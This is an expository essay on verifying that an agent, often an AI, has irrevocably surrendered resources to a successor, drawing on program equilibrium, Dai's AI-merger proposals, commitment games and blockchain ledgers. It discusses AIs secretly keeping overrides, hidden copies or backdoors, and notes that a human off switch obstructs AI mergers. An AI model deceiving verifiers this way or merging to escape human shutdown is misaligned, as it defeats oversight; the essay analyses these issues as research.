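# Verifying that an agent has irrevocably surrendered control of resources to a successor

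## What an irrevocable handover is and where the idea comes from

An irrevocable handover is a transfer of resources in which the giver also gives up every means of taking them back. An agent may want to make one to bind itself to a promise that it may later want to break. It can pass its money and machines to a successor with a fixed strategy, so that keeping the promise no longer depends on the agent's will. This only helps if other parties believe the handover is irrevocable. They can watch resources leave the agent's account and still suspect that the agent has kept some way of getting them back.

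Suppose an agent A owns forty million dollars and a warehouse full of computers, and a rival B owns about as much. They have agreed to lend their computers to a shared project. Both gain if both contribute, but each gains even more if it keeps its own computers while the other contributes, and B knows A well enough to expect A to do this. So A writes a program, A', and publishes its strategy, which is to contribute if B contributes and to withhold the computers otherwise. A then transfers the money and the computers to A' and announces that it no longer controls them. If this is true, B is now dealing with A', and B's best move is to contribute. But if A can still redirect the computers, B is still dealing with A and has the same reason as before to expect A to keep them for itself.

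A is the predecessor and A' is the successor. B is the verifier, which is any party that needs convincing that the handover is final. Control means the practical ability to decide what happens to a resource, whoever holds the legal title. An override is any means by which the predecessor can still direct, stop or replace the successor, or take the resources back.

### Commitment, keys and ledgers

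Giving up an option can help an agent only by changing how others act. A general who burns the bridge behind the army loses a line of retreat, but an enemy who sees the smoke has to plan for an opponent that will not withdraw. If the enemy can't see the fire, or suspects that there is a ford a mile upstream, the general gains nothing by burning the bridge. Likewise, A gains nothing from the handover if others can't see it or suspect that A kept an override, which would let A take back control just as the ford would let the army retreat.

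When the resources are digital, most of the evidence B can get comes from a few cryptographic tools. A private key is a secret number that authorises actions, and anyone who knows it can act as its owner. The owner uses it to compute a public key, which anyone may see because nobody knows a practical way to work backwards to the private key. The owner signs a message by combining it with the private key to produce a digital signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and the check fails if even a comma has changed. A valid signature therefore proves that someone who knew the private key signed this exact text, but not who signed it or how many others know the key.

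A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and for a good hash function nobody knows how to find two files that give the same string. A can publish the hash of its successor's program today, and B can check next month that the program it is shown is the same one. Hashes also let someone commit to a secret. A party picks a number, adds a long random string so that nobody can guess the combination, publishes the hash, and later reveals both. Everyone can then confirm that the party did not change the number.

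The last tool is the public ledger, a shared record of transfers. Many computers each keep a copy, and rewriting an old entry would take more resources than almost anyone has. On Bitcoin, the best-known public ledger, an entry in effect assigns an amount to a public key, and whoever knows the matching private key, a secret number, can sign a new entry that passes the amount on. If A holds its forty million dollars in this form, it can transfer them to A' in full view of B and everyone else. The warehouse is harder to hand over because a ledger entry can't give A' physical control of a building. A' would have to control it through passwords, leases and the cooperation of whoever has the door key.

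Computer records are easy to alter, so people hoped early on that cryptography could turn them into proper evidence. *Cryptography and Evidence*, Roe's Cambridge doctoral dissertation on the limits of this approach, describes the hope that a protected message could convince an impartial adjudicator that a disputed event had occurred. Cryptographers call this non-repudiation, meaning that the signer cannot credibly deny it afterwards. Such evidence establishes that an event happened. The transfer is the only event in A's announcement, and most of what B needs to know is about what is true after it.

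### Four claims in one announcement

When A says that it has handed everything to A', it makes four claims, and they are easy to run together:

- Transfer: the resources moved to the successor.
- Exclusivity: nobody except the successor controls them.
- Irrevocability: the predecessor cannot regain control later.
- Fidelity: the successor really runs the published strategy.

A transfer can be real without giving the new owner exclusive control. If someone sells a house but keeps a spare key, the land registry can prove the transfer, but the seller can still walk in. The buyer can solve this by changing the locks, which makes every old key useless, however many exist. Searching the seller for keys would never settle the matter, because there could always be another. A' could try something similar with money on a ledger by moving it to a new key. That helps only if A has never seen the new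 key, which depends on A' and the machine it runs on.

A shopkeeper puts the weekend's takings into a safe with a time lock that nobody can open before nine on Monday. Until then the shopkeeper has no control over the money, so a robber's threats are pointless, but on Monday the shopkeeper gets all of it back. Similarly, a predecessor can lack control now without having lost it for good. Whether this matters depends on B's timetable. If B has to decide by Sunday and the consequences are over by Sunday night, a time lock works as well as a permanent one.

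Suppose a king who is going abroad hands the seal, the treasury and the army to a regent, who rules alone for years. The king could end the regency with one letter. He may never write it, but a foreign court negotiating with the regent has to consider that he could. The regent has to consider it too, and will avoid doing anything that would prompt a recall. An override can therefore affect people's decisions even if no one ever uses it. It also makes the regent's control less exclusive, because a regent who governs with the king's reaction in mind is already sharing some control with him.

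Fidelity can fail while everything else holds. The king could give up all his power for good, and the regent, who had promised peace, could still declare war the next morning. Exclusivity can also fail while fidelity holds. A' may run its published program exactly while A keeps control of the warehouse's power switch, and B could read every line of the code without learning about the switch. When the override is inside the successor's own program, the two properties become hard to tell apart. A line in the published code that reads "obey A" is easy to spot, but a backdoor, a hidden feature that changes the program's behaviour for someone who knows the trigger, is not.

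### Freeman's procedure

The proposal to bind an AI by replacing it came out of work on programs that read each other. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, for games in which players submit programs instead of choosing moves. AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, explains that each program gets the other's source code as input when it runs and can base its move on that code. If both players submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect", both cooperate, and neither could do better by submitting something else. In ordinary game theory, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in a single round of a game like A and B's project, because each player does better by holding back, whatever the other does.

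All this assumes that the players see each other's real source code. The rules of a formal game guarantee this, but outside one, A can send B a listing of a friendly program while running another, so the listing doesn't prove which program A is running. Inspecting A directly may not help much either. Even if B has the true code, Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can decide what an arbitrary program will do.

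On SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI and the far future, Tim Freeman proposed a way around the problem. Suppose A wants to prove to B that it runs source code S. A agrees to let a new machine, A', replace it. A and B watch the construction of A' together, and both see that A' will run S. When A' is complete, A shuts down and gives all of its resources to A'.

B follows one new machine from its first component onward, so B never needs to find out what is inside A, which may be old, sprawling and full of things A would rather keep private. After the handover, A's code doesn't matter because A is no longer running and no longer owns anything.

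Nearly all of Freeman's procedure, though, concerns one of the four claims, fidelity, which B tests by watching the construction and comparing what it sees with S. The other three claims, transfer, exclusivity and irrevocability, all depend on the final step, in which A shuts down and gives everything away. The procedure gives B no way to check that this step has happened.

### Dai's mergers

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, arrived at the same idea of giving everything away, but through economics. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to the same mailing list, starts from two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but increase agency costs, the losses that arise when managers and staff pursue their own interests.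 Dai argued that AIs could merge without increasing agency costs. They would build a third AI to optimise a weighted average of their two utility functions, which rank outcomes numerically by how much an agent values them, and then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Each would only have to verify the new AI while it was being built, which Dai thought much easier than finding out what code an existing AI runs. Freeman's procedure has the same advantage.

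Minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves might instead all adopt a common utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that they had done so. Dai noticed that when only two such groups are left, there is no third party to do the checking.

An AI would not always agree to hand over its assets in this way. Dai's follow-up two months later, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), gives an example. One AI wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips, and another wants at least 60% turned into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. A merged AI that adds the two utilities will pursue whichever goal has the better odds, even if the difference is tiny. The AI with the slightly worse odds can foresee this, so it refuses to merge.

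The other example concerns beliefs. Two AIs find a locked safe, and each is 90% confident that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. Trying one costs a dollar. The contents are worth 3 units of utility to each AI, and spending the dollar elsewhere would bring 2. Separately, each AI expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from its own guess, so it tries the combination. A merged AI that averages their beliefs gives each guess a 45% chance and expects only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, so it tries neither, and both AIs would therefore rather stay separate.

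These refusals are especially relevant to irrevocable handovers. An AI that could take its assets back might merge on a trial basis, but if the handover is final, it has to settle every such disagreement with the successor's design beforehand.

In 2009 Dai combined this line of thought with Freeman's by adding one step to Freeman's procedure, in which B also shuts down and gives its resources to A'. The two agents then become a single machine running code that both have approved. Dai named the underlying technology "secure joint construction" and argued that it is no harder to build than Freeman's original. Dai also conjectured that merging and reading each other's source code make the same kinds of cooperation possible, because AIs that knew each other's code would probably all rewrite themselves to use the same decision procedure. They would then amount to one machine spread over several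 locations.

Dai wanted this to replace courts. Two AIs that could merge securely could enforce an agreement without a trusted third party. Dai did not address the separate problem of how they would reach an agreement.

A critic in the discussion asked for a set-up definite enough to program and run, and Dai replied with a small model. Every player sends a program to a construction service, which builds one machine for each distinct program it receives. Each player then decides whether to transfer its resources to the machine built from its program. If it does, the machine makes all of that player's moves from then on. In equilibrium, all players send the same program and all transfer. The program cooperates if everyone did so and defects otherwise.

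### Who transfers first

In the discussion of Dai's proposal, one participant objected that there has to be some way to observe that the irrevocable transfer of authority has really happened. Watching A and B is not enough, since either may have allies, employees or subordinate programs that still owe it allegiance, and the other side has to be able to trust all of them too. The same participant worried that the procedure might require a lot of resources, or even be impossible for agents separated by very large distances.

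The allegiance problem also extends to the humans who oversee an agent. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later post by Dai, points out that an AI that lets a human shut it down or change how it works could probably not merge with an AI that doesn't. The human's off switch is an override held by someone who never agreed to the merger. So a predecessor may be sincere about giving up control and still be unable to give its successor exclusive control.

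The participant also objected that if A transfers first, B can keep its own resources and exploit the successor, and vice versa. Both would like an atomic transfer, in which either both handovers happen or neither does, but the participant did not see how anyone could bring that about.

Cryptographers had met the same difficulty in ordinary commerce. In *Your source code, for sale*, a 2004 message to a cryptography mailing list, Ben called simultaneous release "(provably?) impossible without a trusted third party". A simple argument for this is that if two parties exchange messages in turn, some message must be the first to give one of them everything it wanted, and that party can then stop. Ben suggested a third party that runs a program both sides have agreed on and neither can interfere with. The program checks the payment and the goods and releases both if they are correct. Ben conceded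 that checking the goods, in this case source code, would be hard to do with certainty.

Dai's answer to the problem of order does without simultaneity. The two agents write A' so that neither loses anything by going first. If only A transfers, A' acts exactly as A would have acted. If only B transfers, A' acts exactly as B would have. It carries out the cooperative plan only when both have transferred. Numbers make the effect easier to see. Let the shared project be worth 3 to each side if both contribute and 1 to each if neither does, and if only one contributes, let the contributor get 0 and the other side 5. Left to themselves, both hold back and get 1. With A' programmed as Dai suggests, the choice whether to transfer looks like this, with A's payoff first:

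| | B transfers | B does not transfer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A transfers | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| A does not transfer | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Transferring never costs either side anything, and it pays as soon as the other side transfers too. It no longer matters who goes first.

The sceptical participant accepted the logic but pointed out that it requires the successor to be nearly identical to the agent it replaces, with the ability to make binding agreements as the only real addition. Another idea was to transfer the resources visibly and in small steps, so that neither side ever has much at stake. The sceptic objected that if each step is free of risk, a single big step would be too, and if the steps are risky, the agents can still lose whatever they have already handed over. Some resources also cannot be divided, such as a privilege that an outside party has granted.

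Dai's fix settles the question of order, as long as A' can tell whether B has transferred. B might hand over nine tenths of what it owns and hide the rest, and A' would then begin to cooperate with an opponent that still has resources. A' must therefore verify B's transfer, with the same difficulties B had in verifying A's. B has also watched A' being built and read its code, which is a second weakness. Even if A' acts exactly as A would have, it is worse off against an opponent that has read its plans. In a later exchange about merging AIs, a participant made much the same complaint, that an agent which shares its successor's source code gives up any hidden information in it.

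### Which agreements a merger can enforce

The discussion also produced a small theorem that applies to any two-player game, such as A and B's project. In the merger version of the game, each player submits a complete plan for what both players will do and a fallback strategy for itself. If the two plans match, the joint machine carries them out; otherwise, each player's fallback goes into effect.

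Which plans are stable depends on a quantity called the security value. A player's security value is the highest average payoff that it can guarantee itself, whatever the other player does. If u(a, b) is A's payoff when A plays strategy a and B plays strategy b, then A's security value is

v = max over a of [ min over b of u(a, b) ],

where the strategies may involve chance. In the shared project each side's security value is 1. Holding back brings at least 1 whatever the other side does, while contributing risks ending up with 0.

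A merger can enforce an outcome if and only if the outcome gives each player at least its security value. Enforcing an outcome means making it a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The condition is necessary because a player that got less than its security value would leave the merger and play the strategy that guarantees it more. It is sufficient because both players can submit the desired plan, and each can choose as its fallback the strategy that holds the other down to its security value, even if doing so lowers its own payoff. A player that submits a different plan then faces that fallback and gets at most its security value, so it gains nothing by deviating.

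Chance matters in this proof because a fallback strategy is fixed before the deviating player responds, which can give the deviator an advantage. Suppose A and B each show one side of a coin, and A wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. If A has to pick a side with certainty, it can't guarantee anything better than a loss of 1, but if it could see B's choice first, as a deviator can, it would always win 1. This gap closes when both players may choose at random, because each can toss its coin and the average payoff is 0 whoever moves first. The minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, guarantees that the gap closes in every finite two-player game in which one side's only aim is to hold down the other's payoff.

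The theorem covers many agreements, including some very unfair ones. In the shared project, it covers the outcome in which both A and B contribute. It also covers a lottery in which half the time both contribute and get 3 each, and half the time only B contributes, so A gets 5 and B gets 0. On average, A gets 4 and B gets 1.5. The merger can hold B to this deal because B could guarantee itself only 1 alone. It cannot hold B to always contributing while A never does, because B would then get 0.

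For lotteries of this kind, the plan has to specify a joint probability distribution over both players' moves, because two separate coin tosses would not coordinate those moves. A lottery also resolves the deadlock between the paperclip and staple makers. They could build a successor that tosses a fair coin and then pursues only the winner's goal.

Programs that read each other's code can also arrange a lottery. Each player submits the common program along with a number between 0 and n − 1. The program adds the two numbers and uses the remainder after dividing by n to pick the outcome. If one player chooses its number at random, the other cannot influence the result. With this lottery, the two models enforce exactly the same outcomes, as Dai had conjectured. But Dai saw that the problem of order returns, because a player that sees the other's number before choosing its own can pick the result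 it likes. The programs would need a cryptographic way to produce the random number together, and the standard one is hash commitments. Both players publish hashes of their numbers and then reveal the numbers. If a player refuses to reveal, the other's program can switch to its fallback.

Dai added the transfer of resources to this model as a final step and concluded that it changed nothing, since the joint machine can run the fallback strategies if somebody fails to transfer. This is right about equilibria, but the fallback in the theorem is harsher than the one that makes it safe to transfer first. In the theorem, A' punishes a B that stays out, however much this harms A's interests, whereas in Dai's answer to the problem of order, A' acts as A would have. The two fallbacks are the same in the shared project, because holding back is both A's ordinary choice and the worst it can do to B.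 In games where punishing B also hurts A, they differ, and the agents have to choose between enforcing more agreements and protecting whoever transfers first.

### The missing technology

None of this explains how B can verify the handover. Dai acknowledged in the discussion that the argument assumed the necessary technology existed. The theorem's rules also assume irrevocability, since a player that has transferred its resources has no further moves. The theorem shows what agents could achieve if handovers were irrevocable and everyone knew it.

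Another exchange from the same discussion shows how much the assumption covers. A critic asked what changes when two machines that already do what they have agreed to do become one machine. Dai answered with an example in which two people program a robot together, physically hand it their assets, and then die. Something has surely changed in that case, but much of the change comes from the deaths. Dead people can't come back for their property and have no copies, whereas a program that shuts down may have a copy running somewhere else.

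Later discussions of cooperation between AIs listed practical obstacles to checking that a processor is running the code A says it is. B could attach a debugger, but someone might have tampered with the connection so that it shows false readings. The program in memory could also be replaced after B checks it. And a powerful AI will probably run on many machines at once, so inspecting one machine would not be enough. One participant suggested that people should refuse to deal with an AI unless it compressed itself into a single computer, cut off from every network and simple enough for them to inspect. The reply was that inspecting the compressed AI would reveal nothing about the full-sized one unless the AI could also show that it had deleted every other instance of itself and any other agents under its control.

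## How sure the other side must be

B will rarely be certain that A has kept nothing back, so it has to decide how much doubt it can tolerate. That depends on what B loses if it is wrong and on how likely A is to cheat, which A has good reason to do.

### Why A would keep a way back

Suppose A and B rent out computing time to the same customers. A hands its business to a successor, A', whose published strategy is to charge less than its costs for as long as B stays in the market. If B leaves, it can move to a smaller market that is worth 1 to it, and A's side has the old market to itself, which is worth 8. If B stays and A' really is beyond recall, the price war costs each side 10. But if A has kept a secret override, it will call off the price war when it sees B staying, and the two will share the market, which is worth 4 to each. With A's payoff first:

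| | B leaves | B stays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A kept an override | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |
| A kept none | 8, 1 | −10, −10 |

As long as B can't see whether A has kept an override, A never does worse by keeping one. If B leaves, A gets 8 either way, and if B stays, the override saves A from the price war. B can work this out too, so if it has only A's announcement to go on, it will assume that there is an override and stay, and A will get 4. A could have had 8 if it had been able to give up the override where B could see it.

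B learns very little from A's announcement, because A would make the same one if it had kept an override, such as a password. A might keep one for harmless reasons, to fix bugs in A' or in case the market changes. B still has to worry, since A could use the override to end a price war.

### How much doubt B can tolerate

Let p be the probability, in B's estimation, that A has an override it could and would use. If B stays, it gets 4 with probability p and −10 otherwise, which averages

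4p − 10(1 − p) = 14p − 10.

Leaving brings B 1 for certain, so B leaves only if 14p − 10 is at most 1, which means p is at most 11/14, or about 0.79. B will give way even if it thinks there is a 75% chance that A is bluffing, because staying brings −10 if A is not.

If the price war would cost B only 1 instead of 10, B's average payoff from staying is 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1, and B leaves only if p is at most 0.4. A needs to be more convincing because the threat is milder.

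Suppose A proposes a mutual handover, like Dai's mergers. B gains 3 if A is honest but loses 20 if A has kept an override, because A can then take everything. If p is the probability that A has kept an override, B's expected gain is 3(1 − p) − 20p, so B takes part only if p is at most 3/23, about 0.13.

All these limits follow from one formula. Let D be what B loses by doubting a real handover, and let T be what it loses by trusting a false one. B should act as if the handover is real when p is at most D / (D + T). In the harsher price war, D is 11, the difference between 1 and −10, and T is 3, the difference between 4 and 1. In the mutual handover, D is 3 and T is 20.

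The evidence B needs of a handover therefore depends on the stakes. Higher stakes lower the standard of proof for threats but raise it for cooperation. A sufficiently terrible threat works even when the evidence is weak, whereas a partner that has to make itself vulnerable to A needs very good evidence, even if both have friendly intentions.

### What a check adds

Suppose B can run a check, such as searching A's machines for spare keys. The check never raises a false alarm, but it misses a hidden override 20% of the time. B starts out 90% sure that A has an override, and the check finds nothing.

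Out of 100 such cases, A has an override in 90, and the check misses it in 18 of them. In the other 10, A has no override. So A has an override in 18 of the 28 cases with clean results, and p falls from 0.9 to 18/28, or about 0.64. This is low enough to make B leave the market when a price war would cost it 10, but too high for the milder threat and far too high for the mutual handover.

The same sum is quicker with odds. A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that A has an override, and a clean result multiplies those odds by the miss rate, 0.2, which gives 1.8 to 1. B can also work backwards from its limit to find the worst single check that would satisfy it:

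| Situation | Highest p that B can accept | Highest miss rate, starting from p = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price war that costs B 10 | 0.79 | 41% |
| Price war that costs B 1 | 0.40 | 7.4% |
| Mutual handover | 0.13 | 1.7% |

Repeating a poor check helps B only to the extent that the checks fail for different reasons. If each search independently had a 20% chance of missing the override, two clean results would bring p down to about 0.26 and three to about 0.07, which is low enough even for the mutual handover. But if A's spare key is in a bank vault, a second search of the same machines will miss it for the same reason as the first.

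If B is certain from the start that A would cheat, B will take a clean result to mean that the check missed the override, so p stays at 1 unless the check is perfect.

This matters because B needs a starting estimate, and the obvious way to get one is to ask what A would do if it knew the check was coming. Suppose B plans to leave the market after a clean result and to stay if the check finds an override. An honest A then gets 8. An A that cheats gets 8 one time in five and 4 the rest of the time, or 4.8 on average. A therefore prefers to be honest, and B is right to trust a clean result. Now suppose B is convinced that A will cheat and plans to stay whatever the check finds. An honest A then gets −10 and a cheating A gets 4, so A cheats, as B expected. The same check can therefore lead to trust or to total distrust, depending on what each side expects of the other.

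### When the check is noisy

False alarms make the problem worse. Suppose the check reports an override in 1% of the cases where there is none, and A puts some small value on having an override for fixing bugs. If B is certain that A is honest, it will treat any alarm as an error and leave the market anyway. But then an alarm has no consequences for A, so A will keep its override, and B cannot be certain that A is honest. If neither side chooses at random, the only stable outcome is that A keeps an override and B stays.

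A firm that commits to a large output before its rival decides can often push the rival into producing less. But Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, showed that even slight noise in the rival's observation can eliminate this first-mover advantage. A rival that is already certain what the first firm will do learns nothing from a noisy signal, so it ignores the signal. The first firm then has no reason to stick to the large output.

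A small cost of observing the leader's move undermines commitment just as noise does. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the follower has to pay a little to observe the move, both players end up with the same payoffs as if it were unobservable. A follower that can predict the move won't pay to observe it, and an unobserved leader has no reason to keep its commitment. Verifying a handover is seldom free, so B faces the same problem.

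Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out equilibria in which players choose at random. If players may randomise, Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium, which is close to the outcome under perfect observation when the noise is small. In the counterpart for A and B, with a check that misses 20% of overrides and raises false alarms 1% of the time, A keeps an override in about 4% of cases, just often enough that B is indifferent between leaving and staying after an alarm. B leaves after most alarms and stays after a few, and those few are enough to stop A from cheating more often.

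Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested which equilibrium real players would reach, using economics students in Berlin. The leader chose between a committing move and an ordinary one, and the follower received a signal about the choice. If the commitment worked, the leader earned 4.80 marks and the follower 2.40. If neither side committed, the leader earned 3.20 and the follower 4.80. The students generated the errors in the signal themselves by drawing numbered chips from an urn, and the signal was wrong either 1% or 10% of the time, depending on the version. Each version had twenty leaders, who played five rounds against a new opponent each time.

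With 1% noise, 13 of the 20 leaders made the committing move in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. Bagwell's prediction looked plausible in the first round of the noisier version, but it fit less well as the players gained experience, and the results favour van Damme and Hurkens. However, the students could play several rounds and see after each one what the leader had really done. A and B may lack that advantage, because a final handover happens only once.

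Theorists have not settled which equilibrium players would learn to reach, either. Schlag and Oechsler, in *Loss of Commitment*, compared several models of learning and evolution in Bagwell's example. Only one model always led to the outcome in which commitment works. The others all allowed the outcome in which it fails, and in typical cases only that outcome survived in the long run. However, Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found that commitment can keep its full value in contests where the follower may pay for a more precise signal, again in an equilibrium with random choices.

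Noisy evidence can still be useful, but only if B is willing to act on an alarm even when it thinks A is probably honest, and A knows this. If B explains away every alarm, the check won't deter A.

### Delegates and secret contracts

Handing a decision to somebody with different aims is an old idea in economics. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* traces commitment devices to Thomas Schelling's work of 1956 and 1960 and gives the example of a player who sends an agent with irreversible instructions. Schelling held that a commitment must be irreversible and that the rival must learn of it reliably.

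In the 1980s economists used the idea to explain why owners might want managers who don't simply maximise profit. John Vickers modelled it in 1985 as a game with a preliminary round in which the players appoint their agents. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus the total quantity they produce. If each owner maximises profit, each firm makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. Now one owner hires a manager and publicly promises a bonus of 3 for every unit sold, on top of a share in the profits, so that the manager maximises profit plus bonus. The manager makes 6 units. The rival's best response is to cut back to 3, the price falls to 3, and the first firm earns 18. (The owner can recover the cost of the bonus by paying a lower salary.)

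The rival can do the same. If both owners choose their bonuses this way, each pays 2.4 per unit, and each firm makes 4.8 units and earns only 11.52. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, found that when firms compete on quantity, owners likewise reward managers more for producing an extra unit than that unit adds to profit. When firms sell differentiated goods and compete on price, the reward is smaller than the added profit, because each owner wants a less aggressive manager.

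Delegation can also support cooperation if everyone knows the contracts. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) proved in *Observable Contracts* that delegation can then produce any Pareto optimal outcome, meaning any outcome where no player can be made better off without making another worse off.

If the owner can cancel the bonus contract in secret, the rival has reason to doubt it. Once the rival has settled on 3 units, the first owner no longer wants the manager to make 6, because the most profitable response to 3 units is 4.5, which brings in 20.25 instead of 18. The owner would therefore like to show the rival the contract and then quietly cancel it, and could buy the manager's consent with part of the extra 2.25. A rival who suspects this will not cut back, and both firms go back to making 4 units. The secret cancellation is an override, and the rival's suspicion has the same effect as B's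 suspicion.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, gave the general result that unobservable contracts leave the Nash equilibrium outcomes of a game unchanged if a contract exists that solves the ordinary problems between owner and agent, and if the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz noted that these conditions typically fail in practice. For example, an owner who can't see how hard a salesperson works may have to pay by the sale. A competitor can count on this without seeing the contract, because the owner had its own reasons for writing it that way. Similarly, B can more easily believe in a restriction on A' that A would have wanted anyway.

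Secret delegation can also work in other circumstances. Fershtman and Kalai (1997) found in *Unobserved Delegation* that its value depends on how likely outsiders are to observe it, whether the players may meet again, and whether the principal gives the agent incentives or direct instructions.

Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, studied games in which outsiders can see that a player has hired an agent but can't read the contract. In their example, player 1 makes player 2 either a low offer, which gives player 1 $5 and player 2 $1, or a high offer, which reverses those amounts. If player 2 refuses, both get nothing. Player 2 would accept even $1 when playing in person, so player 1 makes the low offer. But player 2 can pay an agent to play instead, using either a tough contract that rewards the agent for refusing the low offer and accepting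 the high one, or a weak contract that rewards the agent for accepting either offer.

Player 1 makes the high offer only if it is at least 80% sure that the contract is tough. B faced the same problem in the price war, and here the agent can be at most 20% likely to back down. The game has two types of equilibrium. In one, player 2 hires nobody because player 1 would suspect a weak contract. In the other, player 2 hires an agent, usually on a tough contract, and player 1 makes the high offer.

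Koçkesen and Ok argue that delegation is the more reasonable prediction. Agents cost money, and it would be odd to pay one to accept a dollar that player 2 could have accepted directly, so the hiring itself is evidence of a tough contract. This is a good argument against the idea that player 2 hired a weak agent by mistake, but it is weaker against deliberate deception. If player 1 makes the high offer, the two contracts leave player 2 equally well off. If player 1 makes the low offer, player 2 is a dollar better off with the weak contract. Player 2 therefore never does worse with the weak contract, just as A never does worse with a secret override, and a staged handover can be well worth staging if there is a fair chance that B will be deceived.

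Their model also assumes that player 2 and the agent can't renegotiate once the game has begun. Without this assumption, even a public contract may be useless. A tough contract works by requiring the agent to harm its own side in a situation that should never arise. If player 1 makes the low offer anyway, player 2 and the agent can both gain by tearing up the contract, accepting the dollar and sharing it. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, explain that if renegotiation is frictionless, player 1 can foresee this, so contracts have no strategic effect whether or not outsiders can see them. So if A and A' remain free to change their agreement later, publishing it in full may not convince B.

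Renegotiation can fail, however. In one of Gerratana and Koçkesen's examples, player 2 plays in person but has promised a fee to a third party, who reduces it by 1 if player 2 refuses player 1's offer. Player 2 loses exactly 1 by refusing a low offer, so the lower fee makes up for the loss. After a low offer, player 2 would like a new contract that makes accepting better than refusing. But the third party can't see the offer, so it can't tell whether the change would be in its own interest. It suspects that the offer was high and that player 2 merely wants a lower fee, so it turns the new contract down and the old one stands. This doesn't happen in every game. In another of their examples, renegotiation destroys the commitment even though the third party is just as badly informed. Where the commitment does survive, a successor that can't verify A's reasons for a recall is harder to talk out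 of its strategy than a well-informed one.

### Committing the delegate

In most of these models, a signed contract determines what the agent will do. That simplification is reasonable for a salesperson on commission, but less so for A', which is a program that A built. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä surveys how advanced AI systems might bind themselves and warns that some simple tricks remain possible even when an agent opens its internals to inspection. For example, the agent could secretly change something in its surroundings before inviting the inspectors in.

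Another version of the essay, *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, applies this worry to delegation. It cites Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, who studied how delegates with modified incentives can reach outcomes that are better for everyone, and who point out that the process of committing the delegates to those incentives must already be credible. If A' is as complicated as A and differs only in its goals, B may find it as hard to read as A. A could train a delegate for a single negotiation and let B watch the training, much as Freeman proposed for building A'. But carrying out the deal probably takes a more capable and less transparent agent.

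Leskelä also expects threats to be harder to verify than promises, because checking a commitment usually takes some cooperation from the other side. A partner in a mutual handover has reason to cooperate, since it wants to know whether the deal is safe, but the target of a threat does not. If B is known to refuse all inspections, A gains nothing by giving up its override, because B won't see that it has done so. This partly offsets the earlier result that severe threats need little evidence. The exception is a simple, automatic device that B can understand immediately, and such devices suit destructive threats better than complex trade agreements.

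A reader of the essay suggested in a comment that an agent could use a public ledger, or blockchain, to commit itself to a particular neural network. Such ledgers can also run programs that hold money and pay it out under fixed rules, with no single party in charge. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) collects the ways people attack such commitments, where millions to billions of dollars are at stake.

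Many of the attacks target the people or machines that connect the program to the world, rather than the program itself. For example, whoever orders incoming transactions can see what others are about to do, simulate the results, and insert their own transaction just before or after, at the others' expense. An attacker can also block messages so that the program never learns of a rival's commitment. Agents that don't want to reveal their internal settings to one another may ask a mediator to confirm them, but this invites bribery because no single agent can prove that the mediator lied.

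Sun and colleagues illustrate the bribery problem with two cars at a junction that follow a random signal. If both obey, each averages about 4.3 points a round. A driver who bribes the signal's operator for the right of way gets 7, and no single result looks suspicious because the signal is supposed to be random. The bribe works without changing either driver's program. Similarly, A could give up every means of changing A' and still steer it by controlling what it sees.

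The two broad defences are to require a cryptographic proof that a device is running as promised, or to watch for cheating and punish it afterwards. In 2023, such proofs could handle neural networks about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and made them 10 to 20 times slower to run. Most real systems therefore relied on monitoring and penalties. This adds less overhead, but it fails when one successful cheat can bring in far more than the penalty takes away. Sun and colleagues cite an incident in April 2023 in which somebody exploited such an imbalance and caused a loss of $20 million.

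## Why a transfer can be proved and a retained copy is hard to rule out

The stakes determine how much doubt B can accept, but B can reduce its doubt only as far as the evidence allows. That evidence differs greatly across the four claims in A's announcement. If A's money is on a public ledger, B can confirm within a day that A transferred it, without any help from A, but B has no comparable way to find out whether A kept a copy of a key.

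### How a ledger proves a transfer

A signs a message that assigns its forty million dollars to A'. Bitcoin's ledger links money to an address, which is a hash of the owner's public key, so the computers that maintain the ledger check that the signature is valid and that the public key A supplies hashes to the right address.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the money moved, because A could sign a second message that sends the same money to another of its own accounts. Nakamoto solved this in *Bitcoin*, the paper that introduced the currency, by having the network agree on a single order for all payments. Computers called miners extend the ledger by collecting new payments into blocks, each containing the hash of the one before. To add a block to the chain, a miner has to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of trial and error. Only one of A's two messages can enter the chain, because the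 other would then spend money that A no longer has.

To undo the payment later, A would have to replace the block that contains it and redo the work for every block since, while the other miners keep extending the original chain. Participants follow the longest chain, so A would have to catch up and overtake. Suppose A has a share q of all mining power, so that each new block is A's with probability q. Let r be the probability that A ever makes up a deficit of one block. Either A finds the next block, or it falls two behind and has to make up one block twice, so

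r = q + (1 − q)r².

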